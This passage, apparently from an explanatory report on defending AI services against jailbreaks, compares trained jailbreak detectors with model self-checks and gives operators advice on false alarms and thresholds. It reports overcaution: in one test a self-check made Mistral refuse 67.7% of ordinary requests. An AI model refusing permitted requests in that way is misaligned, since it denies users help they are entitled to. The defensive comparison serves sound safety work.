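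Having labelled data is a reason to choose a detector. Hawkins and colleagues had about 1,500 jailbreaks and nine times as many ordinary prompts. Qi and colleagues needed 10,000 training examples, but they started from an existing detector, and half of the examples were disguised requests generated automatically from requests with known labels. An operator with no labelled examples can start with a self-check on a capable model, have staff review what it flags, and later train a detector on the confirmed cases.

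A service that can tolerate few false alarms needs an adjustable threshold and harmless training examples that resemble the attacks. Both are easier to provide with a detector. Such a service should be especially wary of self-checks on small models. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, SelfDefend made Mistral refuse 67.7% of ordinary requests, but Llama 3.1 only 4.4%. If a single harmful answer could do serious damage, the operator may reasonably accept more false alarms, run both a detector and a self-check on every prompt despite the added cost, and block whatever either one flags.
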